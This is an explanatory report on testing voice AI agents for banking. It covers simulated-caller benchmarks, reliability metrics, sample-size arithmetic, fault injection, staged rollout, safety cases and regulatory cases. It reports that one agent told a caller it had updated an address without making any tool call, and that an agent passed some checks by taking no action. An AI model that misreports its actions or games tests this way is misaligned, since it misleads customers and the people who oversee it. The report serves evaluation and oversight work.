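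Scores from different judge models are not interchangeable. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as the older model, but its clarity scores averaged 1.5 points below people's. A bank that switched to it could mistake the change of judge for a sudden decline in its agent. Before switching, the bank should have people and the new judge score the same small sample of calls. It should also log the judge's version with each score.

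## What do tests with simulated callers show?

In a test with a simulated caller, a program plays the customer. The tester decides in advance what the customer wants and what the bank's records should contain when the call ends, so software can check the records without interpreting the conversation. A model that scores a bank's recorded calls, by contrast, has to infer what each customer wanted and may get it wrong. Testers can also run thousands of simulated calls without risking anyone's money.

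### How a simulated call works

Ray and colleagues built τ-Voice from an existing test for text agents. τ-Voice has 278 tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. Each task comes with instructions for the caller, the company's policies, a database and tools for changing that database. A similar task for a bank might tell the caller to request a $480 payment to her landlord and then change the amount to $460. The database would start with no payment and should end with one payment of $460.

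A call then runs as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1) writes the caller's next line, including fillers such as "um".
2. A speech synthesizer reads it in one of seven voices with different accents.
3. Software adds street noise, coughs and the distortion of a telephone line.
4. The agent hears the result, replies and calls tools.
5. After the call, software compares the database with the expected one, and a language model checks that the agent told the caller what she needed to know.

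The call advances in steps in which the caller and the agent each send 200 milliseconds of audio, so they can talk over each other. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt. The simulation can pause while the caller's model works, because the voice services measure time by the audio they receive, not by a clock. Testers can therefore use a slow but capable model as the caller and expose every agent to the same noise at the same points.

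### What the first results showed

The table shows the share of tasks completed in clean conditions and then in realistic ones. The clean calls had American accents and no noise or interruptions. The text model, GPT-5, did the same tasks in writing.

| | All tasks | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (text) | 85% | 81% | 83% | 90% |
| xAI | 51%, then 38% | 48%, then 39% | 46%, then 36% | 58%, then 40% |
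| OpenAI | 49%, then 35% | 71%, then 45% | 48%, then 40% | 28%, then 21% |
| Google | 31%, then 26% | 45%, then 30% | 28%, then 30% | 20%, then 18% |

Most of the gap already existed in clean conditions. Weaker reasoning probably explains much of it, because GPT-5 could think at length before answering. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason this way, completed 54% of the tasks, only three percentage points more than xAI's voice model did in clean conditions.

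In retail, interruptions, backchannels and other overlapping sounds alone cut OpenAI's score from 71% to 57% and Google's from 45% to 33%, while xAI's rose slightly. OpenAI's model stopped for nearly every sound in the same test.

Identity checks caused the most trouble. Agents failed to transcribe names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and they could not do anything else the caller wanted without verifying the caller's identity. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. The failure was visible in the database, where the address had not changed.

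### How scores have changed

Those models date from December 2025 to February 2026. In a later update, Ray and colleagues report that the best score in realistic conditions rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. They attribute the latest 29-point rise to a voice model that reasons before it acts.

The November 2026 scores below come from the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Artificial Analysis also has people talk to the agents. Each participant completes the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unidentified models, and the agent succeeds if its final tool call is correct.

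| | τ-Voice | Success with human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 45.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

The best voice agents are now close to the 85% that text models reach. But the choice of model still matters a lot, and success on simple calls is a poor guide for choosing one. Gemini 3.8 Live did better than GPT-Live with human callers but far worse on τ-Voice, where tasks involve company policies and often several requests. The human callers had easier tasks, so the comparison does not show whether simulated callers are harder to serve than people.

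Human preferences can also mislead a buyer. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that participants' favorite model, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%.

Small differences in τ-Voice scores mean little, partly because the agents did not all run under the same conditions. The Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, states that the scores come from version 2.0 of the test and that GPT-Live ran with a different caller setting and extra instructions. Testers can also get very different results for the same model. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 67% in Ray and colleagues' update, but *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that it scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis tested it. A bank should therefore compare vendors only on scores from the same tester, version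 and setup.

### Passing once and passing every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may get the same request wrong the next time. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running each of 213 scenarios five times with 12 systems. The scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in health care and corporate IT support.

To pass on accuracy, an agent has to leave the database exactly right, stay faithful to the policies and facts it was given, and pronounce details such as codes and amounts correctly. To pass on experience, it has to take its turns at the right time, keep the conversation moving and be brief. The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow, report three figures for each:

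- *pass@1* is the share of all runs that pass.
- *pass@5* is the share of scenarios that pass at least once in five runs.
- *pass^5* estimates the chance of passing five times in a row. If an agent passes a scenario in a share *p* of its runs, that scenario counts as *p*⁵.

The table shows two of the most accurate systems.

| | Accuracy, pass@1 | Accuracy, pass@5 | Accuracy, pass^5 | Experience, pass@1 |
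|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | 50% | 81% | 22% | 1% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 47% | 71% | 28% | 57% |

The cascade scored 81% when only its best run of each scenario counted, but its chance of passing five times in a row was only 22%. A vendor could show a bank only the higher figure. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between the two figures was 44 percentage points.

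The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails the same scenarios each time. Suppose one agent always passes 60% of scenarios and always fails the rest, while another passes every scenario 60% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but pass^5 is 60% for the first and about 8% for the second. A bank could have staff take the kinds of call that the first agent always fails, but it could not do this with the second, which might fail any call.

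No system scored above 50% on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate cascades lost points on experience mainly because they were slow, taking more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to call a tool. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and none of the usual methods for hiding delays, so a bank's engineers could probably do better.

The accuracy score also catches failures that a database check misses. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database correct in 74% of runs but passed on accuracy in 47%. In the 27% of runs that make up the difference, the agent failed another check, for example by misstating a fee or skipping a required confirmation. If a bank's agent sends a customer's $460 before she agrees, the final database is the same as if it had asked first.

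In a smaller set of tests, a French accent combined with coffee-shop noise reduced cascades' task completion rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Speech-to-speech models lost no more than five points on average. But the share of conversations in which they broke policies was about 25 percentage points higher, perhaps partly because they got further into their calls and had more chances to break them.

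### When doing nothing passes the test

In August 2026, Bhosale and colleagues published DuplexWorld, which covers banking, insurance, travel, health care, logistics and guiding a pedestrian through a city. They ran each of 144 scenarios at least five times with each of five commercial models, 3,825 conversations in all. The best model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, passed 49%. GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 43% overall, but only 20% in banking and 67% in travel, so an average across industries could badly mislead a bank.

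Failures tended to cluster in particular scenarios. If GPT-Realtime-2.1 had been equally likely to pass every scenario, its chance of passing three times in a row would have been about 8% (0.433³), but the measured figure was 21%. A bank can therefore learn from rerunning a failed scenario, because the agent may fail it for the same reason each time.

In banking, GPT-Realtime-2.1 left the records in the right state in 69% of conversations, more than three times its pass rate. DuplexWorld can also require the agent to make certain tool calls, or to make or withhold a particular statement. These requirements matter because the right response to a suspicious request is often to refuse it, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing would.

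Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic made no tool call in 53% of the business conversations and passed about 1% of them. Yet it left the right records in 34% to 42% of conversations in four of the five industries. It also had the best score for ignoring distractions, which is easier for an agent that rarely does anything. A bank given a vendor's figure for "correct final state" should ask how many of the tasks an agent could pass by doing nothing.

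### How much depends on the simulated caller

The design of a simulated caller can change an agent's test results. Bhosale and colleagues kept GPT-Realtime-2.1 as the agent and changed only the language model that wrote the caller's lines. In 45 conversations with each model, the agent passed 27% when Gemini 3.6 Flash played the caller, 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% with Claude Sonnet 5. That 31-point range is wider than the gap between most of the commercial agents they compared.

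Technical settings can also have a large effect on results. At its default threshold, the voice activity detector missed some synthetic voices because they were too quiet, and one voice got no reply in any of 27 sessions. Lowering the threshold largely fixed this. A tester who missed the cause might have reported that the agent failed to understand an accent.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the accent results. Ray and colleagues describe their findings on synthetic accents as indicative, not definitive. EVA-Bench used a single French voice, so its results could reflect some feature of that voice other than its accent. These tests are good at showing that an agent may serve some callers badly, but an operator needs recordings of real callers to find out which ones and by how much.

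Simulated callers are also more patient than people and have perfect memories, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. A real customer might forget her order number or hang up after spelling her email address twice, so the scores may be too high for difficult calls. But a person may also repair a misunderstanding in a way the program would not, so the scores could instead be too low.

A simulated caller may fail to follow its instructions. If it is supposed to insist on a flight before 10pm but accepts a later one, the agent could fail the test because of the caller's mistake. EVA-Bench checks each conversation for such errors before scoring it and repeats the call if it finds one. In tests of four systems, 12% of runs had to be repeated, nearly always because the caller had departed from its goal. Seven people also reviewed 50 of the airline conversations and judged every one realistic. That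 shows the individual conversations were plausible, but not that impatience, confusion and anger were as common in them as in real calls.

Ray and colleagues checked whether the simulator caused the failures in τ-Voice. They chose tasks that text models could complete but most voice agents failed in clean conditions, and tasks that most voice agents passed in clean conditions but failed in realistic ones. Two raters looked for the earliest critical error in each of the 91 failed calls on these tasks. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

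| | Failed in clean conditions | Failed only in realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls examined | 43 | 48 |
| Agent made the critical error | 34 (79%) | 43 (90%) |
| Agent's reasoning error | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Simulated caller made the critical error | 9 (21%) | 5 (10%) |

This is good evidence that the agents had real faults, including when they heard the caller correctly. But the simulated caller caused a fifth of the failures in clean conditions. If the same share applied to every task, an agent that scored 50% might have scored up to 60% without the caller's errors. The analysis also can't show whether real customers would have behaved like the simulated ones.

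The reliability of model judges depends on what they measure. Bogavelli and colleagues compared their judges with trained linguists using *kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between the judges and the linguists was between 0.78 and 0.85 on the four measures tested, about as high as among the linguists themselves. When the scores were reduced to pass or fail, agreement on whether the conversation was making progress fell to 0.66, but the linguists' agreement with each other was only 0.55. In the telecom study by Singh and colleagues, the judges disagreed sharply with people about whether the agent had obtained confirmation before irreversible actions. A bank should ask for evidence that the judge is reliable on the particular measure it plans to use.

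Developers can also train a model on a public test. τ-Voice's code and tasks are public, and the tasks are the same as in the older text test. Its designers keep the official caller voices private, which makes it harder to tune an agent to them, but developers can still see the tasks and the right answers. The progress is probably not just memorization, because Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 also came first on DuplexWorld's new scenarios. Still, a bank's best protection is to write tasks based on its own calls and keep them private.

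### What most tests do not check

In a survey of work published up to 2 October 2026, Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations check external state or executed actions. Ten of the 13 rely on a simulated caller or environment. Of the 21 tests that measure whether the agent achieved the right outcome, only five use real human speech. Only one of those five, Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, runs the agent's tool calls, and it uses mock tools.

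The survey also proposes a minimum standard for reporting results, called TRG after three of its parts. A report on a bank's voice agent would have to include:

- **Timing:** how quickly the agent responds, measured between stated points, and how slow its worst responses are. If it decides when to speak, the report also has to cover whether it chose suitable moments.
- **Recovery:** what disrupted the conversation, and whether the agent restored both the conversation and the task. Falling silent after "wait" does not count as restoring the payment details.
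- **Grounded outcome:** evidence from outside the agent that the authorized result came about. If the right response was to do nothing, the report has to show that nothing changed.
- **Multiparty conduct:** whether the agent acted only on requests from people with permission, if more than two parties take part.

Negi and colleagues applied the standard to three published reports, and none complied. In NVIDIA's report on NemotronLabs VoiceChat, the model scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole tool call right, including every argument, only 33.0% of the time. The report includes no check of external state.

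A report on a system with separate models for conversation and tool use came closest to testing recovery. It gives a median response time of 3.14 seconds and a completion rate of 57.3% on EVA-Bench. But the simulated caller received the agent's words as text, so unclear speech could not have caused a failure. The report on Moshi, which has no tools, does not test recovery.

All three reports omit the state of the task after an interruption. Ten more, chosen at random, also failed to comply, and none of them verifies external state.

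TRG checks only whether a report is complete, so an honest report on a dangerous agent could comply in full. Negi and colleagues have no evidence yet that using the standard leads to better decisions. For their survey, an AI assistant proposed many of the works and drafted their classifications, one author accepted each batch, and nobody checked the screening independently. The survey also treats anything a paper does not mention as not done, so more than 13 evaluations may have checked external state.

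Even the tests that check external state are poorly suited to testing what happens when a customer says "No, wait" while her payment is going through. Tools respond instantly in τ-Voice and within one 200-millisecond step in DuplexWorld, so the simulated caller has almost no time to object while one is running. EVA-Bench does not systematically generate interruptions. Joi-Bench-Task, by He and colleagues, has tools that take up to a minute, but its score for withdrawn requests depends on what the agent announces, not on whether the action stopped. A bank can test this case by adding a delay of several seconds to a test copy of its payment software, having the simulated caller interrupt at random points during the delay, and checking whether the account matches what the agent told the caller.

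## How much evidence is enough, and what does live service add?

Suppose a bank makes 200 test calls in which the customer says "No, wait" while her payment is pending, and no payment goes out. How reassuring that is depends on what the bank wants to claim. A testable claim specifies an event, a limit on how often it may happen and the records that will show whether the limit was met. The claim that an agent "responds well to interruptions" is untestable because almost any result would fit it.

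| Property | A claim that can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptible | After a spoken stop, a payment the bank could still cancel goes out in no more than 1 call in 1,000 | Payment records |
| Correctable | A day after a correction, the old value is still in use in no more than 1 case in 200 | A search of every system with a copy |
| Escalable | At least 95% of callers who ask for a person are talking to one within 15 minutes | Telephone connection records |
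| Constrained | No sequence of tool calls refunds a customer more than $200 in a month | An exhaustive check of the refund software |
| Auditable | Staff can reconstruct at least 19 of 20 old calls from the logs | A random draw of old calls |

The refund claim allows no failures because software enforces the cap. The other claims depend partly on speech recognition or on people, so the bank has to decide how many failures it will accept.

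On a line with 100,000 calls a month, a limit of one failure per 1,000 attempts to stop a payment would allow 100 unwanted payments if every caller tried to stop one. If only 2% of callers try, there are 2,000 attempts a month and the limit allows two unwanted payments. A vendor could describe the same agent as failing in 1 call in 50,000 by dividing by all calls, including those about opening hours, so a buyer should always ask what the failures are divided by.

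### Why it takes about 3,000 clean trials

Suppose an agent fails after one in every 1,000 stops. Its chance of completing *N* independent trials without a failure is 0.999ᴺ, which is 82% for 200 trials, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 2,995. A bank that sees no failures in 2,995 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% is the chance that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in such a test, not the chance that the bank's agent is safe.

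In general, the bank solves

(1 − *ε*)ᴺ = *δ*

where *ε* is the highest failure rate it will accept and *δ* is the risk of passing an agent at that rate. For 95% confidence, a shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. The 200 calls above rule out failure rates over about 1.5%, which would still allow 30 unwanted payments in 2,000 stops.

Small tests prove very little about how often an agent fails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), on when to let software agents act without approval, calculates that ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 25.9%. In the freight experiment, a murmured "ok" did not lead to a registered deal in any of GPT-Live's 15 calls, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Pipecat's three failures in 15 calls do not show that it is worse than GPT-Live.

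Large public tests can also provide too little evidence. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the largest of eight test suites for harmful outputs has 2,100 prompts. If none of those prompts produces a harmful output, the result rules out only rates above 0.14%, or about 1 in 700.

Each failure during the test raises the number of trials the bank needs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the bank's limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, it takes about 3,000, 4,740 and 6,290 trials respectively.

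The bank has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it aims for 2,995 clean trials, then extends the test after a first failure and again after a second, its chance of passing an agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 rises from 5% to about 9%. If engineers fix the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

Errors also accumulate over repeated use. If errors are independent, an agent that handles 90% of calls correctly has only a 43% chance of handling eight in a row correctly (0.9⁸). It would need a 99.4% success rate for a customer who calls eight times a year to have a 95% chance of having every call handled correctly.

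### When 3,000 calls are not 3,000 trials

All of this arithmetic assumes that each trial could turn out differently from the others. A bank that runs 100 scripts 30 times each has made 3,000 calls, but if the agent always handles a given script the same way, it has learned only 100 things. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of runs per script and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 3,000 calls are worth about 309, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 1%. With 1,000 scripts and three runs of each, the same number of calls would be worth 1,875. New scripts are therefore usually more valuable than reruns, unless the bank is investigating a failure it has already seen.

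The number of voices matters for the same reason. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same 47 recordings of one speaker to all three freight agents, so that variation in how people say a sentence would not hide differences between the agents. That worked well for comparing agents, but a bank would learn little from 3,000 calls in one voice about how often its agent misses "wait" from other people. Negi and colleagues suggest replaying recorded requests from real speakers and then checking what the agent changed. Recordings cannot react to an unexpected reply, so the bank would still need calls with live people.

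### Causing the failures on purpose

Some dangerous combinations are too rare for ordinary tests. Suppose the reply from the payment software goes missing in one of every 10,000 calls, and the caller says "wait" in one of every 50. If the two are unrelated, both happen in one of every 500,000 calls, or about once in five months on this line. Testers can use *fault injection* to cause the combination on every call by making a copy of the payment software withhold its replies.

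| Fault the testers cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The payment goes through but the reply disappears | The agent admits that it does not know, then looks up the payment without sending another |
| The line drops just after "wait" | The hold stays in place until somebody contacts the customer |
| The software retries the payment after the hold arrives | The money stays in the account |
| The model's supplier stops responding in mid-sentence | A recording plays, and the agent's tool calls no longer work |
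| Nobody answers a transfer | The caller gets a callback or another route to a person |

Testers should vary the timing of the fault, because software may handle a lost connection before it sends a payment but not a tenth of a second afterwards. These tests measure how often the agent fails when a fault occurs, not how often the fault occurs. If the agent fails in 5% of calls with a missing reply, the bank needs live data on how often replies go missing to estimate how many customers are affected. The tests also cover only faults that testers have thought of.

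Paired calls can test a narrower question, such as whether street noise makes the agent miss stops. The bank runs each call twice with the same voice, words and account, adding noise to only one of them. Suppose that in 500 pairs the agent succeeds both times in 460 and fails both times in five. It fails only with noise in 30 pairs and only without it in five. The evidence comes from the 35 pairs with different results. If noise made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to five would occur by chance in fewer than one test in 10,000. Two separate sets of calls would need to be larger to show the same effect, because differences between callers would also affect the results.

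The bank can change other features one at a time in the same way, such as the accent, a pause in the middle of "wait" or who is speaking. Pairs of calls with different correct answers, like those in the ECHO test, also expose an agent that never pays, because it would fail the calls in which the customer says "yes, go ahead".

### What can be proved, and what cannot

Testers can check the software around the model more thoroughly than any number of calls would allow. Suppose the payment workflow tracks five things: whether the caller has passed the identity check (two possibilities), the status of the payment (six), whether the caller's confirmation is missing, current or outdated (three), whether the caller has asked to stop (two) and whether a supervisor has halted the agent (two). That makes 144 combinations. If 12 kinds of event can occur, such as a tool call, a timeout or a stop, there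 are 1,728 cases, and a program called a model checker can examine them all in moments. Banks could test old phone menus exhaustively because those also had a limited number of cases.

The bank might use the checker to look for any sequence of events that sends a payment while a stop is in force. If one exists, the checker prints it. For example, the customer confirms a payment, the software sends the request, the request times out, she says "wait", and an automatic retry sends the payment anyway. Testers might never try these events in this order.

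If the checker finds no such sequence, the result is valid whatever the model generates, because the checker considers every possible tool call at each step. But this is true only if the description the checker used matches the running code, every payment passes through that code, and the payment software does not send payments that are on hold. Engineers can prove that the code matches the description, but for a supplier's service they may have to rely on tests and a contract.

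No comparable proof covers the step from the caller's voice to the stop signal. Five seconds of telephone audio takes up 40,000 bytes, so the number of possible clips has more than 96,000 digits, and they can't all be tested. A larger obstacle is that nobody has defined exactly which sounds mean "stop". Engineers can prove limited facts about some neural networks, such as that very small changes to an input leave the output the same, but a proof that the model recognizes requests to stop would need that definition, and "stop if the caller wants you to stop" is not precise enough. The bank therefore has to estimate how often the model misses a request to stop and prove what happens when it detects one.

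A stop key makes more of the claim provable, because the model checker can cover everything after the key press.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Before the agent talks to customers, the bank can run it alongside its staff. The agent listens to real calls and generates replies that nobody hears, while software logs its tool calls without carrying them out. The bank then compares those tool calls with what its employees did. This exposes the agent to real names, accents and bad phone connections at almost no risk to customers.

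Silent running provides no evidence for the stop claim, because callers cannot interrupt an agent they cannot hear. It also becomes less informative once the agent would have asked a different question from the employee, because the rest of the call would then have gone differently.

Next, the agent might talk to callers while an employee approves each payment. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that if the reviewer catches the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer. If employees block eight payments in 3,000, the bank has to count them as eight failures by the agent, even though no customer lost money. Otherwise, it will decide whether to remove supervision based on how safe the agent was with it.

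A pilot can also help the bank decide which calls to leave to the agent. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes randomly assigning each pilot task one of several thresholds for releasing the AI's answer. Experts grade the answers, and the organization adopts whichever threshold automates the most work while meeting its error limit. The method tests all the thresholds together because an unsafe one may pass by luck. If a bank tested ten unsafe thresholds separately, each with a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. A simple remedy is to allow each only a 0.5% chance, but the bank would then need 5,296 error-free trials instead of 2,995 to show that it meets an error limit of 1 in 1,000.

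When the agent starts taking calls alone, it should get a small share of them. At 1% of 100,000 calls a month, only about 20 callers a month would try to stop a payment, so collecting 3,000 stops would take more than 12 years, compared with six weeks at full traffic. The limited stage can reveal serious faults and show whether live calls resemble the tests, but the bank has to establish the rate of rare failures mostly in the laboratory.

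The bank should write down in advance what will end the trial. One rule would be to disable payments after a single unwanted payment in the first 200 stops. This would catch 98% of agents that fail 2% of the time, but would also wrongly halt 18% of those that fail 0.1% of the time. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test to the results every day would produce many more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

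Reviewers should also record unexpected kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sensibly instructs reviewers labeling these failures to describe what the agent did rather than what it supposedly understood, to treat a user's complaint or correction as evidence, and not to invent failures.

The number of kinds of failure seen exactly once can then be used in a classic statistical estimate of the chance of meeting a new kind. If six kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 independent pilot calls, the chance that the next call contains a new kind is about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. At full traffic, that rate would mean about 200 such calls in the first month, so the bank would have good reason to extend the pilot.

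Companies do not always wait for a full analysis before expanding an agent's use. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba tested a supervised text-chat agent on Taobao for 17 days, across 680,676 chats, and gave it to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. Managers could have followed the results as they came in, but one day left little time to weigh the lower customer ratings that the researchers later found.

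Repeating the trials after each change to the agent need not take long. Testing 3,000 three-minute calls produces 150 hours of audio, but a bank could finish in three hours by running 50 calls at a time. The exhaustive check of the workflow remains valid if the workflow and its connections have not changed, which is another advantage of keeping the workflow outside the model.

### A safety case for "wait"

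A *safety case* is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it and states the assumptions along the way. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have used safety cases for decades. For the bank's stop claim, one might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out until the customer has said "yes" to this payee and amount | Exhaustive check of the workflow, plus trials of misheard answers | Another route to the payment software |
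| After her "yes", the agent recognizes at least 99.3% of stops before the delay window closes | About 450 clean trials with different speakers | Real callers who speak more quietly |
| A recognized stop always holds the payment | Exhaustive check, plus fault injection | A fault that nobody tried |
| Live calls resemble the tests | Staged release and a random review of calls | A change in who calls, or why |

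The 99.3% comes from the bank's limit of two unwanted payments a month. Suppose that of 2,000 stops a month, 1,700 come before the customer's "yes" and 300 after it. If the agent misses an early stop, no money moves, because the payment still needs a "yes". Late stops don't have that protection, so the agent can miss only two of the 300, which means catching 99.3% of them. Those two misses would use up the whole limit, so a careful bank would aim higher to leave room for misheard answers.

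Current speech detection is not good enough for this. The best of the 14 systems that Jiang and colleagues tested missed 5.5% of interruptions. At that rate, about 16 of the 300 late stops would fail, roughly eight times the limit. Some callers would repeat themselves in time, but those who spoke too softly the first time may do so again. The bank could lengthen the delay window, announce a stop key during it, or require approval in its app for large payments. It could also lower its claim to 1 in 100, which would be true.

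A safety case is mainly useful for finding this gap before launch. The main danger is that the people writing it set out to justify a decision already made. In 2009 an official British review of the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who gains nothing from the launch should therefore try to disprove each step of the argument.

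### What experiments with real callers have shown

Experiments on live calls are older than today's voice agents. *Duplex Conversation in Outbound Agent System* (Jin, Yang and Wen, 2021) described an agent for outbound calls. It fetched text from its speech recognizer every 300 milliseconds to decide whether to interrupt, according to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems. In 2022, researchers at Alibaba reported a live A/B test, which sends some real calls to a new version and the rest to an old one, of another system for natural turn-taking. Such comparisons were therefore practical four years ago. Both systems predate voice agents built on large language models, so a bank cannot use their results to predict how often a current agent will miss an interruption.

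In the largest experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants assigned to the agent were more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a person (9.73% compared with 8.70%), and more likely to start the job and stay for a month. Recruiters had mostly not expected more offers, with 36% predicting that the agent would lead to fewer and 15% predicting more. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that those hired through the agent were no less productive.

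The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the agent caused the improvement. But 7% of its interviews had technical difficulties, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. An agent can therefore improve the average result while failing thousands of people. A recruiter reviewed every interview before making a decision, and the agent had no power to hire anyone or move money, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can safely make payments. The company supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

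A bank also needs to know how often human staff fail at the same work. Auditors from TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the US tax agency (the IRS), listened to 200 recordings sampled from nearly 3.8 million calls to human staff (*Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues*, 2026). They found poor service in 52 (26%). In 14 calls the employee gave inaccurate information, and in nine the employee announced a transfer that never happened.

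The same kind of audit would suit a voice agent, and using the same criteria would allow a fair comparison with staff. A sample of 200 is large enough to measure a problem that affects a quarter of calls but far too small for one that affects 1 in 1,000. A faulty update to an agent can affect every caller at once, while one employee's mistake affects that employee's callers.

### What incidents and enforcement have shown

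In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, but it reversed the decision in August. The bank admitted that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that the bank had claimed the bot reduced call volumes, when calls were rising and team leaders had to answer some of them. The union was a party to the dispute, so its account needs some caution, but the bank's apology supports its main point. The case shows that a bank can misjudge how many people it still needs. Neither side published results from the calls the bot handled, so the case is not evidence that it handled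 them badly.

US regulators have acted against companies that exaggerated what their voice agents could do. Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system's "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that this figure accounted only for intervention by restaurant staff. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a later version. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

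A buyer who sees a high automation rate should therefore ask who else can hear the call or act on it. Remote workers could be a good safeguard, but the vendor would then be selling the combined performance of people and software. The buyer would need to know what happens when those people are busy.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI in August 2025, alleging among other things that it had deceptively marketed "conversational AI" as a replacement for human customer service representatives. A settlement announced in March 2026 bars the company from misrepresenting its products. The FTC suspended most of an $18 million judgment because the defendants could not pay, and they owe $50,000. Both cases concern what companies told investors or customers, so neither provides a failure rate for stopping, correcting or transferring a call.

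### Who holds the missing data

Public agencies publish more about their telephone lines than most companies do, but they often don't report whether automation solved the caller's problem. Automated services on the US Social Security Administration's national line handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before. In a post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains that callers served only by the automated system do not get this survey, so the 87% figure excludes them.

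One such caller could easily go unnoticed. KFF Health News describes a former agency employee who called about his son's benefits and got stock answers to a question he had not asked. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only after the bot seemed to malfunction. His experience shows that a caller can struggle to get past the bot, but nobody outside the agency can work out how often this happens.

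In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, recommended measuring whether voicebots resolve taxpayers' issues. The IRS resisted, replying that its surveys already ask whether the bot helped. Measuring resolution would be better, because surveys miss people who hang up in frustration, and a customer who wrongly believes that the bot fixed her problem will give it a good score.

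Even internal figures may be unreliable. When TIGTA (2026) examined the text-chat service of an IRS collections unit, the reports showed one employee handling as many as 603 live chats at once. The IRS had expanded the service without any performance measures.

Several organizations each hold part of the evidence about a bank's voice agent. The bank has the recordings, payment records and complaints. The telephone company knows which calls dropped, and the model's supplier knows what it changed and when. Bank supervisors can demand much of this, but their examinations are usually confidential. A researcher with only one of these sources could know the number of failures but not the number of calls, or the number of calls but not how many failed.

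The supplier may be the first to see a very rare fault. If a fault affects one call in a million, a bank with 100,000 calls a month will see it about once every ten months and may dismiss it as a fluke. Across 50 such banks using the same model, it will occur about five times a month. A bank should therefore require its supplier to report serious faults found at other customers, and agree to report its own to the supplier.
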